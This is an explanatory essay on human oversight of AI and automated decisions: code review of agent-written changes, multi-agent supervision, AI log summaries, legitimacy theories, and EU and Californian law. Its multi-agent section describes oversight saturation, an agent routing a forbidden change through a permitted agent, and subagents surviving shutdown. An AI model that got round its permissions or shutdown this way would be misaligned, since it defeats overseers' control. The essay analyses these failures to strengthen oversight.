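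A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient, as the researchers point out. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but they miss faults that nobody notices, as do the error rates that reviewers report.

Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and people revert half of them, so the revert rate is 1%. If 4% are faulty and people revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes that leave a fault in the product rises from 1% to 3%. Flat revert rates therefore rule out a large rise in faults only if people are noticing them about as well as before, but the company was reading less of its code.

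If a company merges three times as many changes and still reverts 1% of them, it has three times as many failures to deal with. At this company, the number of reverts per developer rose, though more slowly than the number of pull requests. Bug fixes grew faster than other changes, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code. Their measures also don't capture service failures or code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

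The company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit its use, so other firms may see smaller changes. Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, compared with about 80% later for work without AI, so some of the gap predates the agents.

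Developers also seem to choose what to leave unread. In projects that sometimes merge changes without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that nobody had reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the figures were all between 8% and 14%. Focusing on the riskiest changes is sensible if people judge the risk correctly, but tests may look safe because they don't alter the product. The fault in the agency's repair was in its tests, and a reviewer who skipped them would have missed it and taken the tests as a reason to trust the new rule.

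### Twenty agents and one supervisor

The agency could also divide the repair among several agents, with one choosing test claims, another rewriting the rule and a third installing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains why this makes oversight saturation more likely. As the number of agents grows, so do their activity and the number of ways they can affect each other. Five agents can form 10 pairs, while 20 can form 190. If each of the 20 asks the same supervisor for five approvals an hour, she has 36 seconds for each of the 100 requests, with no breaks and no time to check how any two requests interact.

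Automation bias and approval fatigue can then develop unnoticed, because the reviewer clears her queue faster and nothing has gone wrong yet. The report therefore recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each request, how often they override it and how many planted errors they catch. If reviewers have more work than they can handle, the agency should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

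Adding reviewers doesn't help much if nobody can reconstruct what happened. Suppose the agent that rewrites the rule isn't allowed to change the live system. It asks the installing agent to make the change, and that agent, which has permission, treats the request as a legitimate instruction. The first agent's log shows only a message and the second's an authorised change, so the breach is visible only to someone who reads both logs and knows what each agent was allowed to do. Stopping an agent may not be enough either, since agents it started can keep running unless the shutdown reaches them too.

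METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in the July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reading 70,000 items at ten seconds each would take one person almost five weeks of full-time work.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a test of whether people still understand such a system. Reviewers would receive a completed piece of work and reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The agency would record how accurate they were, how long they took, which exchanges between agents they missed, and how confident they felt. The paper gives no results or pass mark for the test. But the test measures comprehension much more directly than an approval rate does, and it would immediately identify reviewers who are confident but wrong.

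### Letting an AI read the logs

When nobody can read the logs, organisations can have an AI model read them and report to people. To find out why users interrupt Claude Code, Anthropic had Claude analyse 500,000 interruptions, each with the surrounding part of the session, and group similar reasons. Staff then merged some closely related groups and edited the groups' names. Anthropic published a short list of reasons with percentages, which shows that users supplied missing context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people in a way that protects their privacy.

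Such a list can reveal patterns that no reader of single sessions would notice. Its accuracy depends on Claude's labels, and Anthropic's manual checks found a consistent error. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for instance when a log contained text written by a person who wasn't directing the agent. It was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved. Anthropic therefore treats its finding that 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop as an upper limit.

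Suppose, as an invented example, that 600 of 1,000 actions have a human involved and the model labels all 600 correctly. If it also reports a human in 130 of the other 400, the summary will show 73% human involvement when the true figure is 60%. Someone who checks only the actions labelled as unsupervised will find no mistakes, because those labels are all correct. For an overseer, overstating human involvement is worse than understating it, because it makes unsupervised actions look supervised.

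Anthropic's analysis also leaves out groups with too few actions or customers, which protects privacy but removes rare uses. Its researchers couldn't read the underlying customer data, so they checked the labels against internal data where possible. An agency with the right to read its own logs can do better, but it has to decide which logs to open.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and an AI summary lists 20 as risky. A reviewer could check in an afternoon whether those 20 warnings are justified, but she would learn nothing about the 9,980 actions the summary left out. If ten of those were also risky, a random sample of 300 omitted actions would have about a 26% chance of including at least one. She could plant known problems in a copy of the log and see whether the summary mentions them, but that tests only the kinds of problem she has thought of.

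A second AI model could check the first one's summary against the entire log, which she can't do. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that an AI evaluator may make the same errors as the system it evaluates. For example, both models might treat passing tests as proof that the agency's new income rule works.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw record of its actions. This would reveal whether the agent had reported a test it never ran. In the agency's case, though, the agent truthfully reported that it had repaired the rule for seasonal workers and that all its tests had passed. It never tried the rule on claims that the agency had granted, and the log has no entry for this missing test because nobody thought of it. An overseer would notice the gap only if she already knew that changing an income rule can take money away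 from people who now receive it.

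## Must anyone understand the decisions for them to be legitimate?

Understanding a system helps overseers find its errors, but that matters less if the system makes few of them. Suppose the benefits agency's officials used to get 10% of claims wrong, and the agency replaced them with a machine-learning model that gets 5% wrong. The agency decides a million claims a year, so it now gets 50,000 more of them right. But nobody, not even the people who built the model, can say why it refuses a particular claim, so the agency can't give the fruit picker a reason when he asks for one.

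If the refusal is wrong, he plainly has a complaint. Philosophers disagree about whether he has one if the refusal is right, and about whether the rest of the public has one.

### Danaher's argument

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what the people involved can do. He doesn't mean that computers seize power, and he thinks many such systems do a lot of good. His concern is legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to make binding decisions about people. He argues as follows:

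1. Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in the procedure and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise comes from a debate about rule by experts. If good results alone made a government legitimate, the people who know best should rule, which the philosopher David Estlund calls epistocracy. Estlund objects that a procedure must also be justifiable to the people under it, in terms they can understand. Danaher applies the same objection to accurate software. He still thinks results matter, since a respectful procedure that led to terrible decisions wouldn't be legitimate either.

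Danaher also says roughly how much people need to understand. Workers in Amazon's warehouses know that an algorithm puts goods wherever there is space because this is efficient, although none of them could keep track of the shelves. Danaher thinks such a general understanding isn't enough when a state coerces people. Citizens don't need every technical detail, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind a decision. The agency wouldn't meet this standard by telling the fruit picker that its model is right 95% of the time.

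### Secret, difficult or beyond anyone

The second premise depends on why people don't understand a system. Danaher separates privacy worries about hidden data collection from worries about systems that human reason can't follow. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and Automated Decisions*, uses Jenna Burrell's finer division. Some systems are opaque because their owners keep them secret, some because few people can read code, and some because the model's workings don't correspond to any reasoning a person could follow.

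An agency can end secrecy by publishing its code, and people can learn to read code or find someone who can. But they still wouldn't understand the agency's new model, even if every line of it were public. Anyone who read the old three-month income rule, by contrast, could see what was wrong with it.

Danaher expects incomprehensible systems to spread because companies and governments have strong reasons to keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that no person chose, and programs increasingly build on one another. Someone could understand each program separately and still not understand the decision they produce together.

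That is a prediction about technology, and it needn't hold everywhere. The test case assumes that the agency must choose between an accurate model and one people can read. A real agency should first find out whether a readable model would be nearly as accurate.

### Four ways to keep people involved

Danaher doesn't recommend dismantling these systems. They can help understaffed tax authorities find evasion, and they may treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, although programmers can build in their own biases. He considers four ways to keep the systems and still let people participate, and doubts that any one of them would be enough.

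Human review is the most familiar proposal. A reviewer can't assess reasoning she can't follow, so the law would have to allow only models that experts understand. Citizens and courts would then depend on those experts, which replaces algocracy with epistocracy. People already rely on experts in public life, but Danaher regards this as a compromise to overcome if possible. His standard seems too demanding. A claimant who needs a lawyer to understand the benefit rules isn't ruled by lawyers, as long as she can choose another one and a court can hear both sides.

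He also considers improving people's minds with drugs or implants. Modest improvements might let citizens understand as much as experts do, but wouldn't help with a model that no expert can understand. A third proposal is "sousveillance", in which citizens record what officials do. That gives them evidence about the officials, but not about how the software produces its decisions.

The last option is to give everyone their own algorithm. Danaher objects that individuals lack the data that governments hold, that they would depend on whoever built their assistant, and that they might just defer to it. (He also discusses merging human minds with machines, which he finds speculative and possibly incompatible with being an individual.) AI assistants have since become common, so the fruit picker can ask one why he was refused. It could explain the benefit rules and help him write an appeal. But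 it couldn't inspect the agency's model, so any explanation it gave of the model's output would be a guess.

Danaher thinks some combination of review and enhancement is the most promising response, but he isn't optimistic. His argument doesn't settle the test case, because he would weigh the 50,000 avoided errors against the loss of understanding and gives no rule for doing so. It does support overseeing the system before it makes any decisions, since a caseworker who rechecks refusals can't restore that understanding once the agency has bought a model nobody understands.

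### Queen Oona and the silent sage

Chomanski weakens Danaher's first premise. In his version, legitimacy comes in degrees, and a lack of understanding is a reason to think a decision less legitimate, though other reasons can outweigh it.

He first argues that a government can't claim a decision is comprehensible merely because somebody with enough time and money could understand it. He compares publishing code that takes expensive training to read with holding a legally required public consultation in a place people can reach only by helicopter. Everyone is allowed to attend, but the poor can't afford to get there. Most voters also have little reason to learn about a child-welfare or benefits algorithm that will probably never affect them, and many of the people it does affect can't afford the training.

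Chomanski then asks what the alternative is. In his example, Queen Oona judges criminal cases, and hunger, prejudice and her favourite team's results influence her verdicts. She starts to consult a sage who never explains her opinions, and trustworthy auditors find that Oona's verdicts become more accurate. That looks like an improvement, as would a skill that Oona acquired through experience but couldn't put into words. If the auditors then find that the sage alone is even more accurate, and by deferring to the sage, Oona becomes as accurate as she would be with the skill, Chomanski sees no reason to object. Whether Oona relies on the skill or the sage, she sometimes can't explain a correct verdict.

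Human explanations are also less informative than they look. Chomanski cites research on judges who said they considered defendants' ties to the community when setting bail but in fact followed the prosecutors' recommendations. Comparing an opaque machine with a judge who reports her reasons accurately therefore holds the machine to a standard that real judges do not always meet.

On this view the agency may use its model, provided the 5% figure is sound, and checking that requires strong system-level oversight. The auditors in the story are trustworthy and can recognise a correct verdict, but the veterans' board's accuracy figure left out many of the faults a court later found. Somebody has to understand how the agency measured its errors, even if nobody understands the model.

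A stated reason can also be useful when it isn't the real one. If an official refuses the fruit picker because she is in a bad mood but writes "income too high", he can still send his pay slips and prove her wrong.

People can also resist improper orders, which accuracy figures don't measure. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with one another and can resist from within. If a minister told the agency to refuse claims from a town that voted against him, some officials would object or resign, while a model would apply the instruction to every claim. This is a reason to keep people involved even if they add no understanding of the decisions.

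### Does the agency owe the applicant a reason?

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that legitimacy does require understanding. Her argument starts from people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their case to decision-makers and adapt their behaviour to the rules. This matters most when an institution has power over people who can't simply leave it. The fruit picker, for example, has no other benefits office to apply to. Unless he is told why his claim was refused, he doesn't know whether to correct his wage record, appeal, or wait until November and apply again, even if the refusal is right.

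Vredenburgh's argument favours decision-level oversight, because the person affected needs to know which rule the agency applied to him and which facts it used. She also holds that the drawbacks of a right to such explanations are tolerable. The test case makes that claim harder to defend, because going back to the officials would mean 50,000 more wrong decisions a year, many of them refusals of people who need the money. *No right to an explanation* argues instead that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right.

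Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher's argument is too simple, because opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the government's duties to the public or of the public's rights. This correction is useful because it requires critics to say which duty the agency has broken. If the agency owes the fruit picker a chance to contest the refusal, it wrongs him by staying silent. But if an official would hear his claim afresh whenever he asked, the model's opacity might not violate that duty. The right level of oversight then depends on the duty. The duty to hear him concerns a single decision, but an overseer has to compare many decisions to check whether the agency has met a duty not to discriminate.

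But Volkov goes further and argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have these obligations in the way human ones do, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and critics of algocracy need new grounds. That may be true of a state actually run by software. In the test case, however, a public agency chose the model and sends the letters, and using a model doesn't remove the agency's duties.

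### What everyone else may ask

The duty to explain may be owed mainly to the public. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that those in power must follow proper procedures and have authority from the people they govern, and that the public must be able to tell whether both conditions are met. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter wardens by a secret random draw and keeps no record. None of the wardens can show that they have authority, so the town has failed to give them any.

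Lazar holds that authorities must be able to explain a decision when called on, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but needn't explain every decision. They can show that single decisions meet the standards or that the whole system does, depending on the stakes and what is feasible. He concentrates on systems, and holds that the public should be able to find out, for example, what rules and data a system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse its decisions, and who authorised it.

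Lazar also answers the argument from accuracy, which is that most patients would prefer a mysterious treatment that works to a well-understood one that works less well. He replies that trials can test the treatment, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. The benefits agency meets these conditions only in part. It can check its decisions against the law, but it saves money whenever it refuses a claim, so claimants have less reason to trust it. Lazar would therefore want much more than the 5% figure, and a model whose rules nobody can state would fall short of one of his basic requirements. Because he treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, that model could still be more legitimate than one with the same fault that is also kept secret.

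Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* (2025) shifts the focus further from individual decisions to the system. She distinguishes five things a government could justify: the result in one case, the decision rule, the goal it set the algorithm, how well it trained the algorithm to reach that goal, and the effects on society. She wants it to concentrate on the last three. In the test case, the agency chose the model that makes the fewest errors overall. That choice treats refusing a hungry family as no worse than paying somebody who isn't entitled, and parliament can debate it without knowing how the model works.

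Pamuk is wary of explanations that only tell people what to change. A child-protection system might tell parents that they would keep their child if they moved house. They would have little choice but to obey, and no way to question the advice. But publishing technical details gives power to the experts who interpret them. Allegheny County was unusually open about its child-welfare tool, yet researchers still disagree about whether it is biased, and she thinks officials never publicly justified the choices behind it.

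Her disagreement with Lazar is clearest over the algorithm that set England's exam grades. In her view it broke no law, was properly authorised and followed rules, so it met his criteria. The public still rejected it, because people thought it unfair that good pupils at large state schools lost the most. That was a political judgment about how the system distributed benefits and burdens, which a check for proper procedure would not have produced.

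Public argument has limits too, since it may not protect small groups. It worked for exam grades because hundreds of thousands of families had a stake in them. Seasonal workers are few, and a majority might be persuaded by the agency's justification and leave the errors that affect these workers uncorrected.

### A reason for every refusal

The agency may be able to have both accuracy and reasons, although the test case makes them look like alternatives. Suppose 200,000 of the million claims should fail and 800,000 should succeed, and the model gets 5% of each kind wrong. It then makes 10,000 wrongful payments, 40,000 wrongful refusals and 190,000 correct refusals.

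Now suppose the agency refuses a claim only if an official reads the file and can state a legal ground for refusal. She is wrong 10% of the time, twice as often as the model, and her mistakes are independent of the model's.

| | Model alone | With a stated ground for every refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrongful payments | 10,000 | 29,000 |
| Total errors | 50,000 | 33,000 |

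The official finds no ground for 36,000 of the wrongful refusals, but she also misses the ground for 19,000 correct ones. She is less accurate than the model, but total errors fall because the two make different mistakes. At 12 minutes a file, reviewing the 230,000 refusals would take about 28 full-time staff.

Real officials are unlikely to be so independent, since they know the model has refused the claim, and a faulty wage record would lead both to err. If they noticed only half of the wrongful refusals, the total would be 49,000, hardly better than with the model alone. Even then, every refused applicant would have a reason they could contest, and the decisions would be no less accurate.

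The reason would come from the official, though, not the model. Lazar distinguishes a justification, which shows that a decision is acceptable, from an explanation of how someone reached it. A justification probably gives the fruit picker most of what he needs, but it isn't enough for the public. Officials at the Dutch tax authority could point to a missing document in many of the files they checked, while the risk model was using nationality to help choose those files.

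### Who has to understand what?

People with different jobs need to know different things about a system. Much of the disagreement comes from asking whether "people" understand it, as if they all needed the same knowledge.

| Person or body | What they need to understand | What they can do with it | Level of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Which condition he failed, and on what facts | Correct the facts, appeal or plan his next claim | Decision |
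| Official who hears his appeal | Whether the law and the evidence support the refusal | Confirm or replace the decision | Decision |
| Overseer of the system | How often it errs, for whom, in what conditions, and what a change would do | Repair, restrict or stop it | System |
| Legislature | What the agency wants it to achieve, which errors it accepts, and who gains and loses | Change its aims or forbid it | System |

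None of them has to follow the model's calculations from beginning to end, but none can do another's part. Parliament may understand the aims perfectly even when the fruit picker's wage record is wrong. The fruit picker may understand why he was refused without knowing that seasonal workers get twice as many refusals.

An incomprehensible model causes the most trouble for the overseer. The agency measured the model's 5% error rate on past claims, and she can't foresee which new circumstances will make it fail. If a frost closes every orchard in the region, she may not learn that the model mishandles the resulting claims until the refusals have gone out. She would then have to switch it off, so the agency needs to keep enough officials who can decide claims without it.

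## What depth of oversight does the law require?

A law that requires oversight may require someone to examine one person's file, the design of the software or a year of results. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) argues that the law should require both decision-level and system-level oversight. She has three concerns: automated decisions may be wrong or biased, they may treat people as data instead of individuals, and nobody may be able to justify the grounds for them. No single approach addresses all three, so she would combine rights for individuals with regulation of whole systems.

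Kaminski's example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. It gives the fruit picker individual rights to see his data and, in some cases, to challenge a refusal. It also imposes systemic duties that apply even if he does nothing. For instance, the benefits agency must study the risks of its software before using it. She calls the systemic side "collaborative governance" because regulators and the organisations they regulate work out the details together.

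In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2019) describe the individual rights as tools for "legibility", or making a system understandable to the person who invokes them. They think impact assessments can connect these rights to oversight of the system as a whole. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out an assessment if it evaluates people extensively by automated means and bases decisions with legal effects on the results, even if an official makes the final decision. If an agency's assessment showed how the income rule treats seasonal workers, the agency could use the same analysis to explain a refusal to one of them.

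But the GDPR doesn't oblige the agency to publish the assessment. *Binary Governance* notes that the regulation mostly leaves the public out of its collaboration with organisations, so individual rights may have to provide some of the missing accountability. One claimant's story can also convince people who aren't persuaded by statistics. But these rights only help if claimants use them, and many don't.

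### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on a law, which must contain suitable safeguards of its own. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, much of the early debate was about whether people also have a right to an explanation.

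In 2018, European data protection authorities finalised guidelines that try to close the loophole Green criticises in the word "solely". Under the guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An inspector can check most of these requirements without finding out whether the reviewer catches any errors.

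In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA about the score, the company explained its method only in general terms. It argued that the details were a trade secret and that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

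The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the score was poor. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had nobody to ask how SCHUFA had calculated the score, because the lender didn't know.

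The judgment's test is how much a score influences the outcome, not who formally issues the decision, but it sets no threshold. A 95% agreement rate like Viogén's therefore wouldn't settle whether officials draw strongly on the software. The case also concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it is somewhat unclear how the test applies when an agency's staff review the agency's own software.

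### What the applicant can ask to know

In February 2025, the same court clarified the right to an explanation in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. The court held that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, because she needs it to contest the decision.

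The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A company can't satisfy the duty by sending the person affected a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation.

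An agency could make such a comparison even for a model that nobody understands, by running the model again with different figures. But the comparison might not reveal a bad rule. The agency could truthfully tell the fruit picker that he would have qualified if he had earned 400 euros less in September. He knows his September wages are correct, so he might give up, although the real fault is the three-month wage projection. He would learn this only if the agency also explained the procedure, as the court's general test requires.

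This duty requires detail about a single case, but it concerns what the applicant learns. After reading the letter, the applicant could understand the software better than the official who reviews the refusal.

### What regulators now ask of a reviewer

The checklist that the EDPS issued in May 2026 is much more detailed about reviewers. It recommends that they be trained on the system's known failures, see a plain-language reason for each decision, and have a maximum workload for each shift. They shouldn't do other tasks while reviewing, and they should get "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. At least two people should independently review decisions with legal effects, with a fixed procedure for settling disagreements.

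Some items concern measuring performance. The institution should periodically test how well its reviewers decide without the system, and insert artificial anomalies to record how accurately and quickly they respond. It should also log every override and report error detection and override rates to managers as performance indicators.

An institution can tick off training with an attendance list, but it needs results to tick off the planted anomalies. The checklist sets no pass mark for those results, so a reviewer who found one planted error in ten would meet its terms as long as somebody recorded the figure. The checklist also has limited legal force. EU institutions can use it to assess themselves, but the EDPS states that it isn't a formal test of compliance.

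The checklist also proposes auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%. The audit would include favourable and unfavourable outcomes, so unlike most appeals, it would also cover wrongly granted benefits. But a fixed share can be too much for a large institution and too little for a small one. At the invented agency, 10% would mean 100,000 files a year, which would take about 12 full-time staff, although a random sample of 1,000 would give a good estimate of the error rate. An institution with 300 decisions a year would read only 30, and if it found no errors in them, its true error rate could still be almost 10%.

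### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit duty to make oversight possible. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits. It would clearly cover the agency's machine-learning model, but it might not cover the old income rule, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Much of the damage from MiDAS and Robodebt came from simple averaging, so the software's technical type is a poor guide to how much oversight it needs.

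A system can still be high-risk even if a person signs off on its decisions. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance looks at a system's actual influence on employment decisions, even if a human formally makes them. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA.

*Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

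The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies | Know that wage projections fail for seasonal workers, and notice a rise in their refusals |
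| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that she may accept a recommended refusal too easily |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 0.82 is a probability or a ranking |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Pay a claim that the software refused |
| (e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | Hold back all letters without losing claimants' records |

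Clauses (a) and (c) are about comprehension, and clause (a) is unusually ambitious because it requires knowledge of the whole system. But an overseer also needs to be able to foresee the effects of her own intervention, and the article does not require this. She could satisfy every clause and still give a training place to one applicant without realising that she has taken it from someone with a better claim.

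The clause on automation bias requires too little. The provider must enable the overseer to remain aware of this bias, but even training doesn't eliminate it. A provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough. The clause doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs.

The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. The deployer can't act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

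Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 40% of false matches and rightly confirms 90% of true ones. If two checkers judge independently, both will confirm 16% of the false matches, but also only 81% of the true ones. If the second copies the first, the figures stay at 40% and 90%. The benefit therefore depends on the two people checking "separately". The Act's recitals indicate that automatically logging the two verifications could be enough. A log can show that two people clicked at different times, but not that the second looked at the face before seeing the first person's answer.

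The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the Act sets no limit on how many files a competent person has to review in a day.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has a training certificate. An experiment could give her files with planted errors and compare her decisions with and without the provider's explanations. The experiment comes much closer to testing for the "effective" oversight that the article requires, but a good result with 40 files a day wouldn't show that the same person is effective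 with 160.

### Monitoring after the system is in use

Article 14 concerns what people can do while a system runs. The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers must monitor the system too. If they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months.

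This duty can reveal failures that a reviewer of single files would miss. For example, a provider whose software serves ten benefits agencies could discover that the software refuses seasonal workers too often in all ten. To do so, the provider needs useful data from the agencies, which the wording allows for but does not guarantee because it refers to data that deployers "may" provide.

Article 72 is also one of the few provisions that address interdependence: where relevant, the provider must analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. This should cover a program that records the wrong household size and passes it to a second program that calculates the benefit. The requirement applies less clearly when ten employers' systems reject the same applicant, because those systems may never exchange any data.

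Six months of logs may also be too little. If an orchard closes in October and the agency wants to compare this year's claims with last year's, it needs at least twelve months of records. Six months is the Act's minimum, so the agency can keep logs longer if data protection law allows it.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people significantly affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if the decision isn't solely automated.

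### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date.

| Systems | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems listed by use, such as benefits, hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
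| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in their design |

The rule in the last row could leave a large gap. A firm that starts using a hiring system before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to comply with Article 14 for that system. The Omnibus also weakened the general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development.

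The EU gave delays in technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), published in December, gives the same dates. By then the Commission had recognised the first standard under the Act, but Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that this standard covers providers' quality management rather than human oversight. The Commission has until September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires.

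The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the Commission proposed several amendments. One would clarify that a company can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* noted in August 2026 that the changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation. Arthur Cox's December report adds that the Council, which represents the member states, had agreed its position.

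### Appeals and audits for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act includes both kinds of oversight and assigns them to different people. If a platform removes a user's post, she has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must have qualified staff supervise its decision on the complaint and can't rely on automation alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so appeals cover errors in both directions. A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from these duties.

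The person who handles a user's complaint about a blocked post has to understand the post and the platform's rules, but doesn't have to find out how many other users' posts the same filter has blocked.

That task falls under the systemic duties of the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess serious risks from their services, including risks to freedom of expression, elections and children, and how their moderation and recommendation systems contribute to these risks. They must then take reasonable measures against them. They also pay an independent auditor to check each year whether they have complied.

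All platforms except the smallest must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. This comes closer to measuring errors than the public database of moderation decisions does. But the platform decides what counts as an error, and it could be as lenient as the veterans' board was unless its auditor rereads a random sample of posts. An auditor who only confirms that the platform has a procedure for calculating accuracy learns little about how accurate the filter is.

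### California's corroboration rule

California's SB 947, enacted on 30 September 2026, requires decision-level review of some disciplinary and dismissal decisions from 1 July 2027 (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer can't rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output.

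The law doesn't require the reviewer to look beyond the system's own data. She may corroborate the output with the data that produced it "or" with other information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. For example, warehouse software might recommend dismissing a man because his scanner recorded 40 idle minutes a day. The reviewer finds the 40 minutes in the scanner log and confirms the recommendation, unaware that the scanner loses its signal at the back of the building. A short interview would have revealed this, but the law doesn't require her to hold one.

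Earlier drafts required more. The California Legislature's *SB 947*, which analyzes one of those drafts, describes a duty to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever a system merely assisted with such a decision. The final law dropped that phrase and limited the duty to decisions that relied primarily on a system, without defining "primarily". The California Assembly notes that the bill was already a narrower version of a 2025 bill that the governor vetoed. The California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) nevertheless presents it as the first law of its kind in the United States.

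The employee must receive a written notice with the decision. The notice states that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the output, and it includes a contact. He can also request a meaningful description of the data about him that the system used. The warehouse worker could then point out the dead spot, but he has already lost his job, and the law gives him no right to a new review.

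Its rule on proof is stronger. In a case about the corroboration duties, once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on it or that it followed the rules. There may be a dispute about when this applies, because that clause begins with "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, whereas the duties concern discipline and termination. ("Deactivation", or blocking a worker from an app, appeared throughout earlier drafts.)

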